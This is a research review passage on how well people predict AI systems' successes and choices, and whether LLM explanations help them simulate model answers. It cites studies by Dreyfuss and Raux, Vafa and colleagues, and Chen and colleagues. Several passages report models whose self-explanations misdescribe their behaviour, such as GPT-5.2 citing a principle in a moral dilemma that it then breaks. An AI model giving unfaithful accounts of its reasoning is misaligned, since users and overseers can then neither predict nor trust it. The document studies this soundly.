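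The argument is stronger for auditing, where the model itself is the object of study and an auditor cannot check every output. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiment, for example, they could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to find and invent apartments that it would misprice. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. Their participants saw the same coefficients but were not asked to look for inputs on which the model would fail.

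Oversight during use falls between auditing and ordinary decisions, because the overseer sees the output but may have little time to check it. Someone who knows where a system tends to go wrong can spend that time on the riskiest cases. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, suggests that people can learn this from experience. Participants who trained with AI help later went against its wrong recommendations more often, and its correct ones less often, than participants who trained without it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends directly measuring how well people recover from AI errors, along with their overall performance.

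Delegation is the decision that most clearly depends on prediction, because a person has to choose whether to hand over a task before seeing any output. This requires a form of success prediction. For example, a homeowner deciding whether to leave a valuation to an AI needs to judge whether its estimate is likely to be closer to the true price than their own.

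## Predicting whether an AI will succeed when tasks look easy or hard to people

A homeowner deciding whether to leave a valuation to an AI may know little about the AI but a lot about houses. They might think an ordinary terraced house is easy to value and a converted windmill is hard, and trust the AI only with the terraced house. This works if the AI struggles with the same houses as people. The homeowner could then score well on a success-prediction test without knowing anything about the AI, because they are judging only how hard each house is to value.

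Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, or how hard it seems to them. Researchers can measure it by the share of people who fail the task or by asking people how hard it looks. Several experiments suggest that people rely on human difficulty when they predict an AI's success, even where it predicts that success poorly.

### A strategy that needs only human difficulty

Suppose a test has ten questions that look easy to people and ten that look hard. A person predicts that the AI will get every easy question right and every hard question wrong. If the AI correctly answers a share e of the easy questions and a share h of the hard ones, the person's score is

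accuracy = ½ [e + (1 − h)].

The table shows this score for three hypothetical sets of questions.

| Set | Easy questions the AI gets right | Hard questions the AI gets right | AI's accuracy | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 60% | 80% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 50% |
| C | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 60% | 20% |

The person follows the same strategy each time and the AI is equally accurate on all three sets. The score falls from 80% to 20% only because the AI's mistakes move from the hard questions to the easy ones.

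Balancing the AI's successes and failures doesn't solve this problem. An AI that gets eight easy questions and two hard ones right is correct half the time, but the strategy still scores 80%. Signal-detection measures don't solve it either. On set A, the person predicts failure for seven of the AI's eight mistakes and three of its twelve correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. On set B, d′ is 0.

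### Mathematics questions and ChatGPT

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested people on questions that resembled set B. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults, but it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty. A question's difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success.

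In the main experiment, 911 online workers each answered ten of the questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person, with no mention of AI. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a small bonus.

| | Random person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected success | 64% | 80% |
| Expected success on the easiest questions | About 85% | About 90% |
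| Expected success on the hardest questions | About 30% | About 65% |
| Change when 10% more people fail a question | −6.5 points | −3.2 points |

People overestimated ChatGPT's accuracy on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. These errors largely cancelled out, leaving their average estimate only two points below its true accuracy, so a researcher who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that they understood it well.

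Expectations fell half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. People may have relied less on human difficulty when judging ChatGPT, or they may have thought it was so good at mathematics that it would find few questions hard. Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the people who had judged a random person. Their expectations fell by 3.5 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. This fits the second explanation, although selecting the most optimistic people also tends to select those whose expectations hardly fell.

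Participants had just tried each question themselves, so its difficulty was fresh in their minds. People who hand over a task without trying it first may give difficulty less weight. Relying on difficulty is also reasonable for someone with no other information, and it would have worked well if the AI had struggled with the same questions as people.

### Learning from one success or failure

People also use human difficulty to decide how much one result tells them. If a student fails an easy question, a teacher concludes that the student is weak, while failing a hard question means much less. A correct answer to a hard question is similarly better evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people apply this reasoning to AI and describe how they judge a task's difficulty for the AI with the formula

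perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty.

A person with λ = 1 assumes that the same tasks are hard for the AI and for people, while a person with λ = 0 knows which tasks are hard for the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 809 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of success on a hard question. The participants then saw whether it had answered another question correctly, and revised their estimates. Success on a hard question raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one, according to the reported slopes. Failure on an easy question lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Since ChatGPT failed easy and hard questions about equally often, failure on an easy question was no more informative than failure on a hard one.

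The researchers acknowledge that similarity between questions could also explain the result for successes. People always had to predict whether the AI would succeed on a hard question, and another hard question was more similar to it than an easy one was.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of learning across many more topics. They used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of language model tests, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

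The researchers call the relationship between what people see and what people then expect the "human generalization function". For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. For example, few people think that a correct answer about a television sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's estimates and used more of those pairs in the next stage.

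The final version of BERT was tested on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. It distinguished pairs that changed people's minds from pairs that did not with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula that used only whether the first answer was correct. People's generalisations are therefore fairly regular, and some of BERT's predictions reflect what people find difficult. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about colour would rarely change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer often would.

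### Why a more capable model could do worse

A model's usefulness depends on which tasks people give it, as well as on how many it can do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can only do arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. A user might correctly see that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. The first model, given only the arithmetic questions, makes no mistakes. The second model still answers twice as many questions correctly, so it is worse only if its mistakes do enough harm to outweigh the extra correct answers.

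To see whether real models had this problem, the researchers compared people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, with the actual answers of eight models. Each answer received the score

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the estimated expectation of success, and α is the weight on mistakes. A person with a given α should use the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 pairs of questions and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows four of the models.

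| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. One likely reason is that a more capable model more often gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second.

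The evidence that GPT-4 was worse is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about questions the model gets wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, the estimated expectation of a correct answer on those questions was a little over 60%, and their scores differ by only 0.013. The score also includes cases where a person with that threshold would never use the model. Nobody in the study chose whether to use a model, since the expectations came from BERT. The comparison does suggest that GPT-4's much greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to anticipate.

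### Separating ability from difficulty

If a person expects an AI to fail, they may think that the AI is weak or that the task is hard for it. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, separated these beliefs with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. They modelled the score that person i expects an AI to get on question set j as

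x(i, j) = f(a(i) − d(j)),

where a(i) is the ability that the person attributes to the AI, d(j) is how hard they think the questions are for it, and f converts the difference into a score with some random variation.

For example, suppose f is the logistic function, which is common in this field, so that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)). A person who perceives the AI's ability as 1 expects 73% success on a task of difficulty 0 and 27% on a task of difficulty 2. If good results raise the perceived ability to 2, these expectations rise to 88% and 50%. However much the perceived ability changes, the person still expects the AI to do better on the easier task. Someone who takes the difficulties from human experience therefore can't learn that an AI is better at the harder task unless they also revise the difficulties.

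Dreyfuss and Raux point out that such a person will tend to use an AI for everything or for nothing. They tested this with easy problems, which people solved 78% of the time, and hard ones, which people solved 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each, so the best choice was to use it only for the hard problems. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or the AI, saw each result, and then made a final choice for each type of problem. The AI was presented to 59 participants as human-like, with a name, and to 58 as a "black box".

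With the human-like presentation, 34% of people ended up choosing the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box. This supports the idea that a human-like presentation encourages people to judge an AI by human standards. However, the black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI, which explains part of the difference. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those shown the black box also chose the AI for everything less often, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level in the later sample.

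Kelly and colleagues found that people do not simply transfer their own sense of difficulty to an AI. Their 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI systems about as accurate as the people on each topic.

Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. If they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected another person to do worse on it too, but their estimate for the AI hardly changed. Among participants who received feedback, a model with separate difficulties for the AI predicted their estimates for the AI slightly better than a model that used their own sense of difficulty. The second model better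 predicted their estimates for other people.

In both this study and the mathematics experiment, people relied less on human difficulty when predicting an AI's success than when predicting a person's, although the results seem to conflict. The tasks also differed, and people may think a computer that stores facts can easily answer a question that stumps someone who never learned the fact, but that a hard mathematics problem is hard for anyone. Averaging over 12 questions also hides differences between individual questions.

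The participants were slow to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Even with feedback, they expected the AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than another person's scores would, although the actual patterns were similar. After 16 sets, they still rated accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

### Behaviour that looks wrong to people

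People can also misjudge an AI because it does a task in an unfamiliar way. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) used a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags on the moon. People usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then descended. The AI had learned on its own to come down outside the flags and slide the ship along the ground into the space between them.

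The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of each of 40 landings, 20 by the AI and 20 by a human operator, and predicted whether each would succeed. The AI and the operator each succeeded in 60% of the landings. Only one of the two groups of participants knew whether the AI or the operator was flying.

| Landings | Successes predicted correctly | Failures predicted correctly | Correct overall |
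|---|---|---|---|
| AI, identified | 61.6% | 54.2% | 59% |
| Human, identified | 69.8% | 65.9% | 68% |
| AI, not identified | 58.6% | 57.5% | 58% |
| Human, not identified | 65.6% | 66.2% | 66% |

Participants predicted human landings better than AI landings whether or not they knew who was flying, so the difference probably came from how the ship moved. Their predictions for the AI were slightly less accurate than predicting success every time, which would have scored 60%. They could still tell the AI's successes from its failures to some extent, with a d′ of about 0.4 when they knew who was flying, compared with about 0.9 for the human operator.

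Participants did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves were no better at predicting either pilot, but they were more confident in their predictions. But most participants rarely landed successfully, so the study is little evidence of what experts could predict. Participants also got no feedback on their predictions, and with feedback they might have learned the AI's method.

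An unfamiliar kind of mistake can also put people off an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to answers that experts have checked. Dewey sometimes picks the answer to a different question. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

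The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw useless answers with the more reasonable misunderstandings.

People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the people who saw unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in later use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

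Both groups judged the same chatbot, so the gap between their estimates came from the examples they saw. An absurd answer from a human adviser would be a good reason to doubt the rest of their advice, but an absurd answer from Dewey may only mean that the matching program measures similarity differently from people.

### Testing for knowledge beyond human difficulty

Researchers can make it harder to score well by judging only how difficult questions are for humans. They can include easy questions that the AI gets wrong and hard ones that it gets right. These are diagnostic items, because someone who knows the AI will make different predictions about them than someone who goes by human difficulty. For example, a test could have equal numbers of easy and hard questions, with the AI getting half of each right. Someone who predicted that the AI would get every easy question right and every hard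 one wrong would then score 50%.

Like other balanced tests, this one differs from everyday use, where a person may predict the AI well by judging how hard a task is for people. Researchers can therefore also report scores on a representative set of questions.

If the questions are already fixed, a researcher can use regression to estimate the influence of human difficulty and of the AI's actual performance at the same time:

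prediction = β₀ + β₁ × human difficulty + β₂ × AI's success rate.

β₂ measures how closely predictions follow the AI's performance among questions that are equally hard for people. In the hypothetical set A, if a person bases predictions only on how hard the questions are for people, those predictions have a correlation of 0.61 with the AI's success. But β₂ is zero because the person makes one prediction for all the easy questions and another for all the hard ones.

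The regression still needs some questions on which human and AI difficulty differ, or it can't separate their effects. It also needs a good measure of human difficulty. The share of people who fail a question may differ from how hard it looks to a particular participant, and β₂ could then partly reflect that person's own sense of difficulty. Asking participants to rate how hard each question looks would reduce this problem. Having people predict how both an AI and a person will do on the same tasks, as several of these studies did, also helps show whether they treat the two differently.

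### Errors on easy and hard tasks in 2026

These experiments tested older AI systems. Current models answer nearly all school mathematics questions correctly, so ChatGPT's pattern of mistakes in 2023 no longer shows where AI fails. People may still use human difficulty to judge newer systems on other tasks, but a recent experiment found less evidence of this than its designers expected.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers controlled the results so that the tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants predicted each result before seeing it. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

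Bids fell as errors increased, averaging 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones, but bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The experiment could reliably have detected a difference of 5 cents, so a true difference that large is unlikely. Easy errors did affect how useful people expected AI to be in general slightly more than hard errors did (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, easy errors also led to lower bids than hard errors, but only after five errors. The researchers found this last result by exploring the data, so it needs confirmation.

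These results do not show that people ignore human difficulty. The new diagrams ranged from easy to hard. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams might bid less for those and more for the hard ones. Someone who had learned the opposite pattern might do the reverse, and their average bids could be the same. Bids also depend on people's attitude to risk and their confidence in writing a good description for the tool. The participants had seen ten results in order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot, while those in the mathematics experiment saw only one result before revising their estimates.

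### Predicting an AI's choices from one's own

Many questions that people give to an AI, such as how much money to risk or give away, have no correct answer, so nobody can predict whether it will succeed on them. People may still judge the AI by human standards and expect it to choose as they would. A preregistration is a dated record of a study's hypotheses and methods, made before the researchers collect any data. *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (AsPredicted preregistration 210,376, 2025) set out a plan to test this expectation with 300 people. It led to He, Shorrer and Xia's paper *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), which they revised in April 2026.

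Participants made nine choices about risk, waiting for money, generosity and strategy. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would make for a user facing the same problems. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true answer.

In one problem, people could give some of their 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. The researchers measured where the average prediction P fell between the average human choice X and GPT-4o's average choice Y:

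relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|).

This measure is 1 if the prediction matches GPT-4o's behavior and 0 if it matches people's. Across the nine problems, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, with the highest value for the 100-token problem. In every problem, people expected GPT-4o to behave much more like the average person than it did.

People's predictions also followed their own choices. For each extra token that a person gave away in the 100-token problem, their prediction for GPT-4o was about 0.35 tokens higher. The link was positive in all nine problems. Everyone was predicting the same model, so these differences could not come from differences in its behaviour. People's own generosity also predicted what they expected GPT-4o to do in a tenth problem that they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers.

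In a later experiment, 300 different people predicted the choices of human participants instead of GPT-4o's. They relied on their own choices about as much, but their average predictions were much more accurate, because most people choose more like other people than like GPT-4o. People who used AI more often were no better at predicting GPT-4o than those who used it less.

He and colleagues accept that newer models may, on average, behave more as people expect. But they think individuals will keep projecting their own choices onto AI, because a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot match the preferences of people who would choose differently.

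## Predicting a language model's answer to a related question

A language model can explain its answers in words, which gives people more information for predicting its behavior than their own choices or their sense of what is difficult. Earlier tests of written explanations asked people to predict the answer being explained, which the explanation could give away. To avoid this problem, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual simulation, which tests whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions.

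In one example, GPT-4 answered yes to the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This sensible-sounding explanation leads readers to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

### From an explanation to a score

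The test has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes follow-up questions that a reader should be able to answer on the target model's behalf.
3. A person infers the target model's answer to each follow-up, or marks it as impossible to infer.
4. The researchers ask the target model the follow-ups and compare its answers with the person's inferences.

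The third step needs rules because people disagree about what they can infer from an explanation. One explanation was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey would not outlive a human. Some people thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would compare the two lifespans. Others thought they could not, because the explanation didn't include the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

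Chen and colleagues therefore asked whether the explanation, together with common knowledge, implies an answer. If it contains nothing that directly helps, the person marks the follow-up as impossible to infer. For example, the statement that citrus trees can grow in Ulaanbaatar does not help anyone predict what the model will say about palm trees there. If the explanation does help, the person follows two rules:

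- Accept the model's claims, even false ones. If the model says that omnivores can use chopsticks, infer that it will say pigs can use them.
- Assume that the model knows any missing facts, and look them up if necessary. If the explanation gives the height of Olympus Mons, a mountain on Mars, and the follow-up asks whether it would stick out of the Japan Trench, look up the trench's depth.

The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study could also decline to predict, but they did so when they felt unsure. Here, people are supposed to decide whether to predict based on what the explanation implies.

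### Precision and generality

Write C for the set of follow-ups whose answers a person can infer, h(x′) for the inferred answer to follow-up x′ and M(x′) for the model's actual answer. Simulation precision is the share of these inferences that are correct:

precision = (number of follow-ups in C on which h(x′) = M(x′)) / (number of follow-ups in C).

Simulation generality measures how varied the follow-ups in C are:

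generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of follow-ups in C,

where α is the similarity of two questions, usually between 0 and 1. A broad explanation should score higher than a narrow one. "Humans do not consume meat" implies answers about Christians, Americans and children, while "Muslims do not consume meat" implies an answer only about Muslims.

Suppose a model answers no to "Would a brick float?" and explains: "Things that are denser than water sink, and things that are less dense float. Bricks are denser than water." The table shows five invented follow-up questions.

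| Follow-up | Person's inference | Model's answer | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a nail float? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a coin float? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a pumpkin float? | Yes | No | No |
| Could you build a raft out of bricks? | No | No | Yes |
| Would a brick break a window? | Impossible to infer | Yes | Not scored |

The person can infer four answers and gets three right, so precision is 3/4, or 75%.

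Generality can be calculated using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two questions share divided by the number of different words across both, ignoring common words such as "would" and "a". The first two questions share "float" and contain three different words ("nail", "coin" and "float"), so their similarity is 1/3. The pumpkin question has the same similarity to each of them, and the raft question shares no words with the other three. The average over the six pairs is (3 × 1/3 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 1/6, so generality is about 0.83. If "Would a marble float?" replaced the raft question, all six similarities would be 1/3 and generality would fall to 0.67.

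Neither measure counts follow-up questions whose answers people could not infer, so an explanation that lets people answer very few questions can still score well on both. Skipped items in the *Anchors* study create the same problem.

Generality also depends on how researchers measure similarity and who writes the follow-up questions. For the same questions, Chen and colleagues report a generality of 0.66 with Jaccard similarity, 0.73 with a measure based on shared word sequences and 0.30 with one that compares meanings. Mixing follow-ups from two language models raised generality by about 12% in relative terms, an increase due more to the question writers than to the explanations.

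### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In the Stanford Human Preference dataset, the models choose the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The models explained their answers either before giving them, which researchers call chain of thought, or afterwards. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together wrote ten follow-ups per explanation for StrategyQA and six for the other task.

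For StrategyQA, each follow-up was judged by three online workers who had passed an exam with at least 9 of 11 correct answers. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. For the preference task, kappa was 0.27, and GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, so the researchers used GPT-4's inferences for that task.

| Precision | GPT-3.5, explains first | GPT-3.5, explains afterwards | GPT-4, explains first | GPT-4, explains afterwards |
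|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Preference task | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on the preference task. Whether a model explained before or after answering made little difference. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reasoning written before an answer to reveal more about how the model reached it. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

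The precision of 80% covers only the follow-ups whose answers people could infer, which were 59% of those for StrategyQA and 79% for the preference task. For StrategyQA, people therefore inferred the answer correctly for only about 47% of all the follow-ups, even though a language model had written them to be easy to infer.

The version of the paper published in 2024 adds a comparison with people. Workers wrote their own explanations for StrategyQA questions and then answered follow-ups. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same questions, so explanations can be more precise than GPT-4's were. However, the workers may have remembered their explanations and tried to answer consistently with them. This can matter a lot for a language model. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues,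 2025), a later study of free-text answers, found that precision rose to 100% when the model could see its earlier explanation.

### Convincing explanations

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate each explanation's plausibility, meaning how well it justified the correct answer. A good explanation had to be factually correct, easy to understand, and include all the important reasons. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and method, and the researchers checked whether the more plausible of the four were also more precise. The average correlation was almost zero (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). They conclude that training a model to give explanations people approve of may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

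The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Each explanation had ten follow-ups, and people could infer answers to only about six of them, so a single mismatch changes an explanation's precision by about 17 points. Scores this noisy would hide much of any real correlation. The 2023 version of the paper says that noise in the judgements of precision or plausibility cannot explain the result, but the 2024 version says this only of plausibility. Hase and Bansal's study offers some independent support, because its participants' ratings of explanations did not predict their accuracy either.

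Plausibility and precision probably go together in extreme cases. As a check on their method, Chen and colleagues took StrategyQA questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Many of these forced explanations must have contained obvious errors, so people would presumably have found them implausible.

### Follow-ups that test world knowledge

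Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that some follow-up questions test a model's factual knowledge more than the accuracy of its explanation. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues' paper, a model answers that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. A dollar bill weighs about 1 gram, so the expected answer is yes. But a model that puts the bill's weight at 2 grams will answer no, even though it is comparing weights as its explanation describes.

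The pumpkin question has the same problem. The model may not have followed the density rule it gave, in which case its explanation was misleading. Or it may have applied the rule but wrongly treated pumpkins as denser than water. The precision score is the same in both cases.

The pea question comes from the instructions that showed a language model how to write follow-ups, not from the reported test items, so the test probably contained similar questions, but nobody has counted them. Chen and colleagues note that a model that does not believe pigs are omnivores could answer that pigs cannot use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation. They told people to rely on human knowledge anyway, because checking the model's beliefs about every missing fact would be slow and difficult.

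Their choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people can predict the model. Users also fill gaps with their own knowledge, and their prediction is wrong whether the cause is a bad explanation or a false belief about pumpkins. The objection does hold against a stronger reading of the score, that every mismatch shows the explanation misdescribed the model's reasoning. To support that reading, a researcher could ask the model for the missing facts, such as what a dollar bill weighs, and score only the follow-ups where it gets them right.

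Precision averaged 80% on StrategyQA, which requires more facts, and 89% on the preference task, although the models were right more often on StrategyQA (76% compared with 67%). Chen and colleagues suspect that precision depends on how complex the model's decision process is. But people judged one task and GPT-4 judged the other, so the difference in precision may not be due to complexity.

Limpijankit and colleagues found a larger gap. People's inferences from GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were 81% to 89% precise for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical advice. The researchers suggest that the method suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. But the language model they used to split each explanation into separate points did so correctly for 96% of the explanations of summaries and only 57% of the medical ones, which may account for some of the gap.

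Missing facts cannot explain every mismatch. Mayne and colleagues used follow-up questions close to the original, such as one about a second patient who differs from the first only in age. In one of their moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone relying on the explanation would have predicted the wrong answer, even though the prediction required no outside facts.

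### Precision without a comparison

Mayne and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues tested people only with explanations, so precision cannot show a simulatability gain.

In the brick example, the explanation does not help the person predict the model's answers. Someone who knows what floats but has not read the explanation will give the same four answers as the person in the table and also score 75%. Repeating the model's original "no" for every question will get all four right.

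The rule about missing facts makes this problem worse. If an explanation is true, a person who fills the gaps with true facts will usually infer the correct answer to the follow-up, which they might have given without the explanation. Precision then depends heavily on how often the model answers the follow-ups correctly. GPT-4's higher precision could therefore mean that its explanations were better than GPT-3.5's, or only that it answered more follow-ups correctly.

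This criticism may also apply to the preference task, even though precision there was 22 points higher than the models' accuracy. That accuracy is for the original questions, and the follow-ups may have been easier. In one sample follow-up, someone asks how to print a design on a T-shirt at home. One reply gives detailed instructions and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. Most people could guess which reply a model would prefer without reading any explanation.

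The experiment with forced explanations shows that the test can detect very bad explanations, but it does not fill the gap either. People who read a false explanation had to accept its claims, so they may have done worse than they would have with no explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing condition without explanations. They showed 28 people StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without seeing explanations and then after seeing them. Language models generated some of the follow-up questions, as in Chen and colleagues' test.

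| Who wrote the follow-ups | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Reading GPT-4's explanations made no real difference to how accurately people predicted its answers to these follow-ups. Across the whole study, which also included follow-ups that the researchers designed, accuracy rose by 2 points, while people's average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

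With 100 questions per row, the study could have missed a modest gain. Its accuracy scores are also surprisingly low. Having to guess every time can't fully explain them, because Chen and colleagues' workers would still have scored about 67% if they had tossed a coin for every follow-up they could not infer. The two studies must therefore have differed in some other way, and the lack of a gain in one may not hold in the other.

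Given this objection, a precision of 80% does not show that explanations help people, but Chen and colleagues' main criticism of the models still holds. When an explanation seemed to make clear how GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 would answer a StrategyQA question, the prediction was wrong about one time in five, and no control group is needed to see that this is a problem.

Other tests with a control condition used language models as predictors and had mixed results. In *ALMANACS* (2023), none of four explanation methods improved predictions on average across topics. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models and found that explanations raised prediction accuracy for all of them, by 4 to 11 percentage points.

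*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), which trains models to give more informative explanations, also compares predictions made with and without the model's reasoning. Hase and Potts filtered their more varied follow-up questions, keeping only those on which the target model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer, so a predictor that gave its own answer would fail. But this filter would keep the pumpkin question, where the disagreement may come from a false belief that doesn't appear in the explanation. Tasks that require few facts reduce this risk, and three of the paper's four main datasets test logic, ethical judgement or legal reasoning instead of general knowledge.

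Even a real gain may come mostly from information that isn't specific to the target model. In their other study, where each follow-up is a second question about the same passage, Hong and Roth gave a predictor the step-by-step reasoning of one model, Llama 3, and asked it to predict the answers of two others. The predictor's exact matches rose by an average of 18.2 percentage points, compared with 20.3 points when it was given the two models' own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, which any competent model's reasoning could have supplied.

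## Predicting how rewording a question changes the answer

People often reword their questions to chatbots to clear up a misunderstanding or add a detail they forgot. Predicting the new answer before sending the reworded question is called counterfactual simulation. Users who know which wording changes matter can tell when an answer depends on how they phrased the question.

### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that alter it

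"Is a tomato a fruit?" and "Would you call a tomato a fruit?" have the same correct answer. "Is it wrong to call a tomato a fruit?" uses nearly the same words but reverses the correct answer. The table shows who can predict how a chatbot that answered the original question correctly will answer after each kind of edit.

| | The chatbot's answer stays the same | The chatbot's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
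| Edit keeps the meaning | Anyone who assumes that the chatbot is consistent | Someone who knows how wording affects this chatbot |
| Edit reverses the correct answer | Someone who knows that this chatbot will miss the difference | Anyone who knows the subject |

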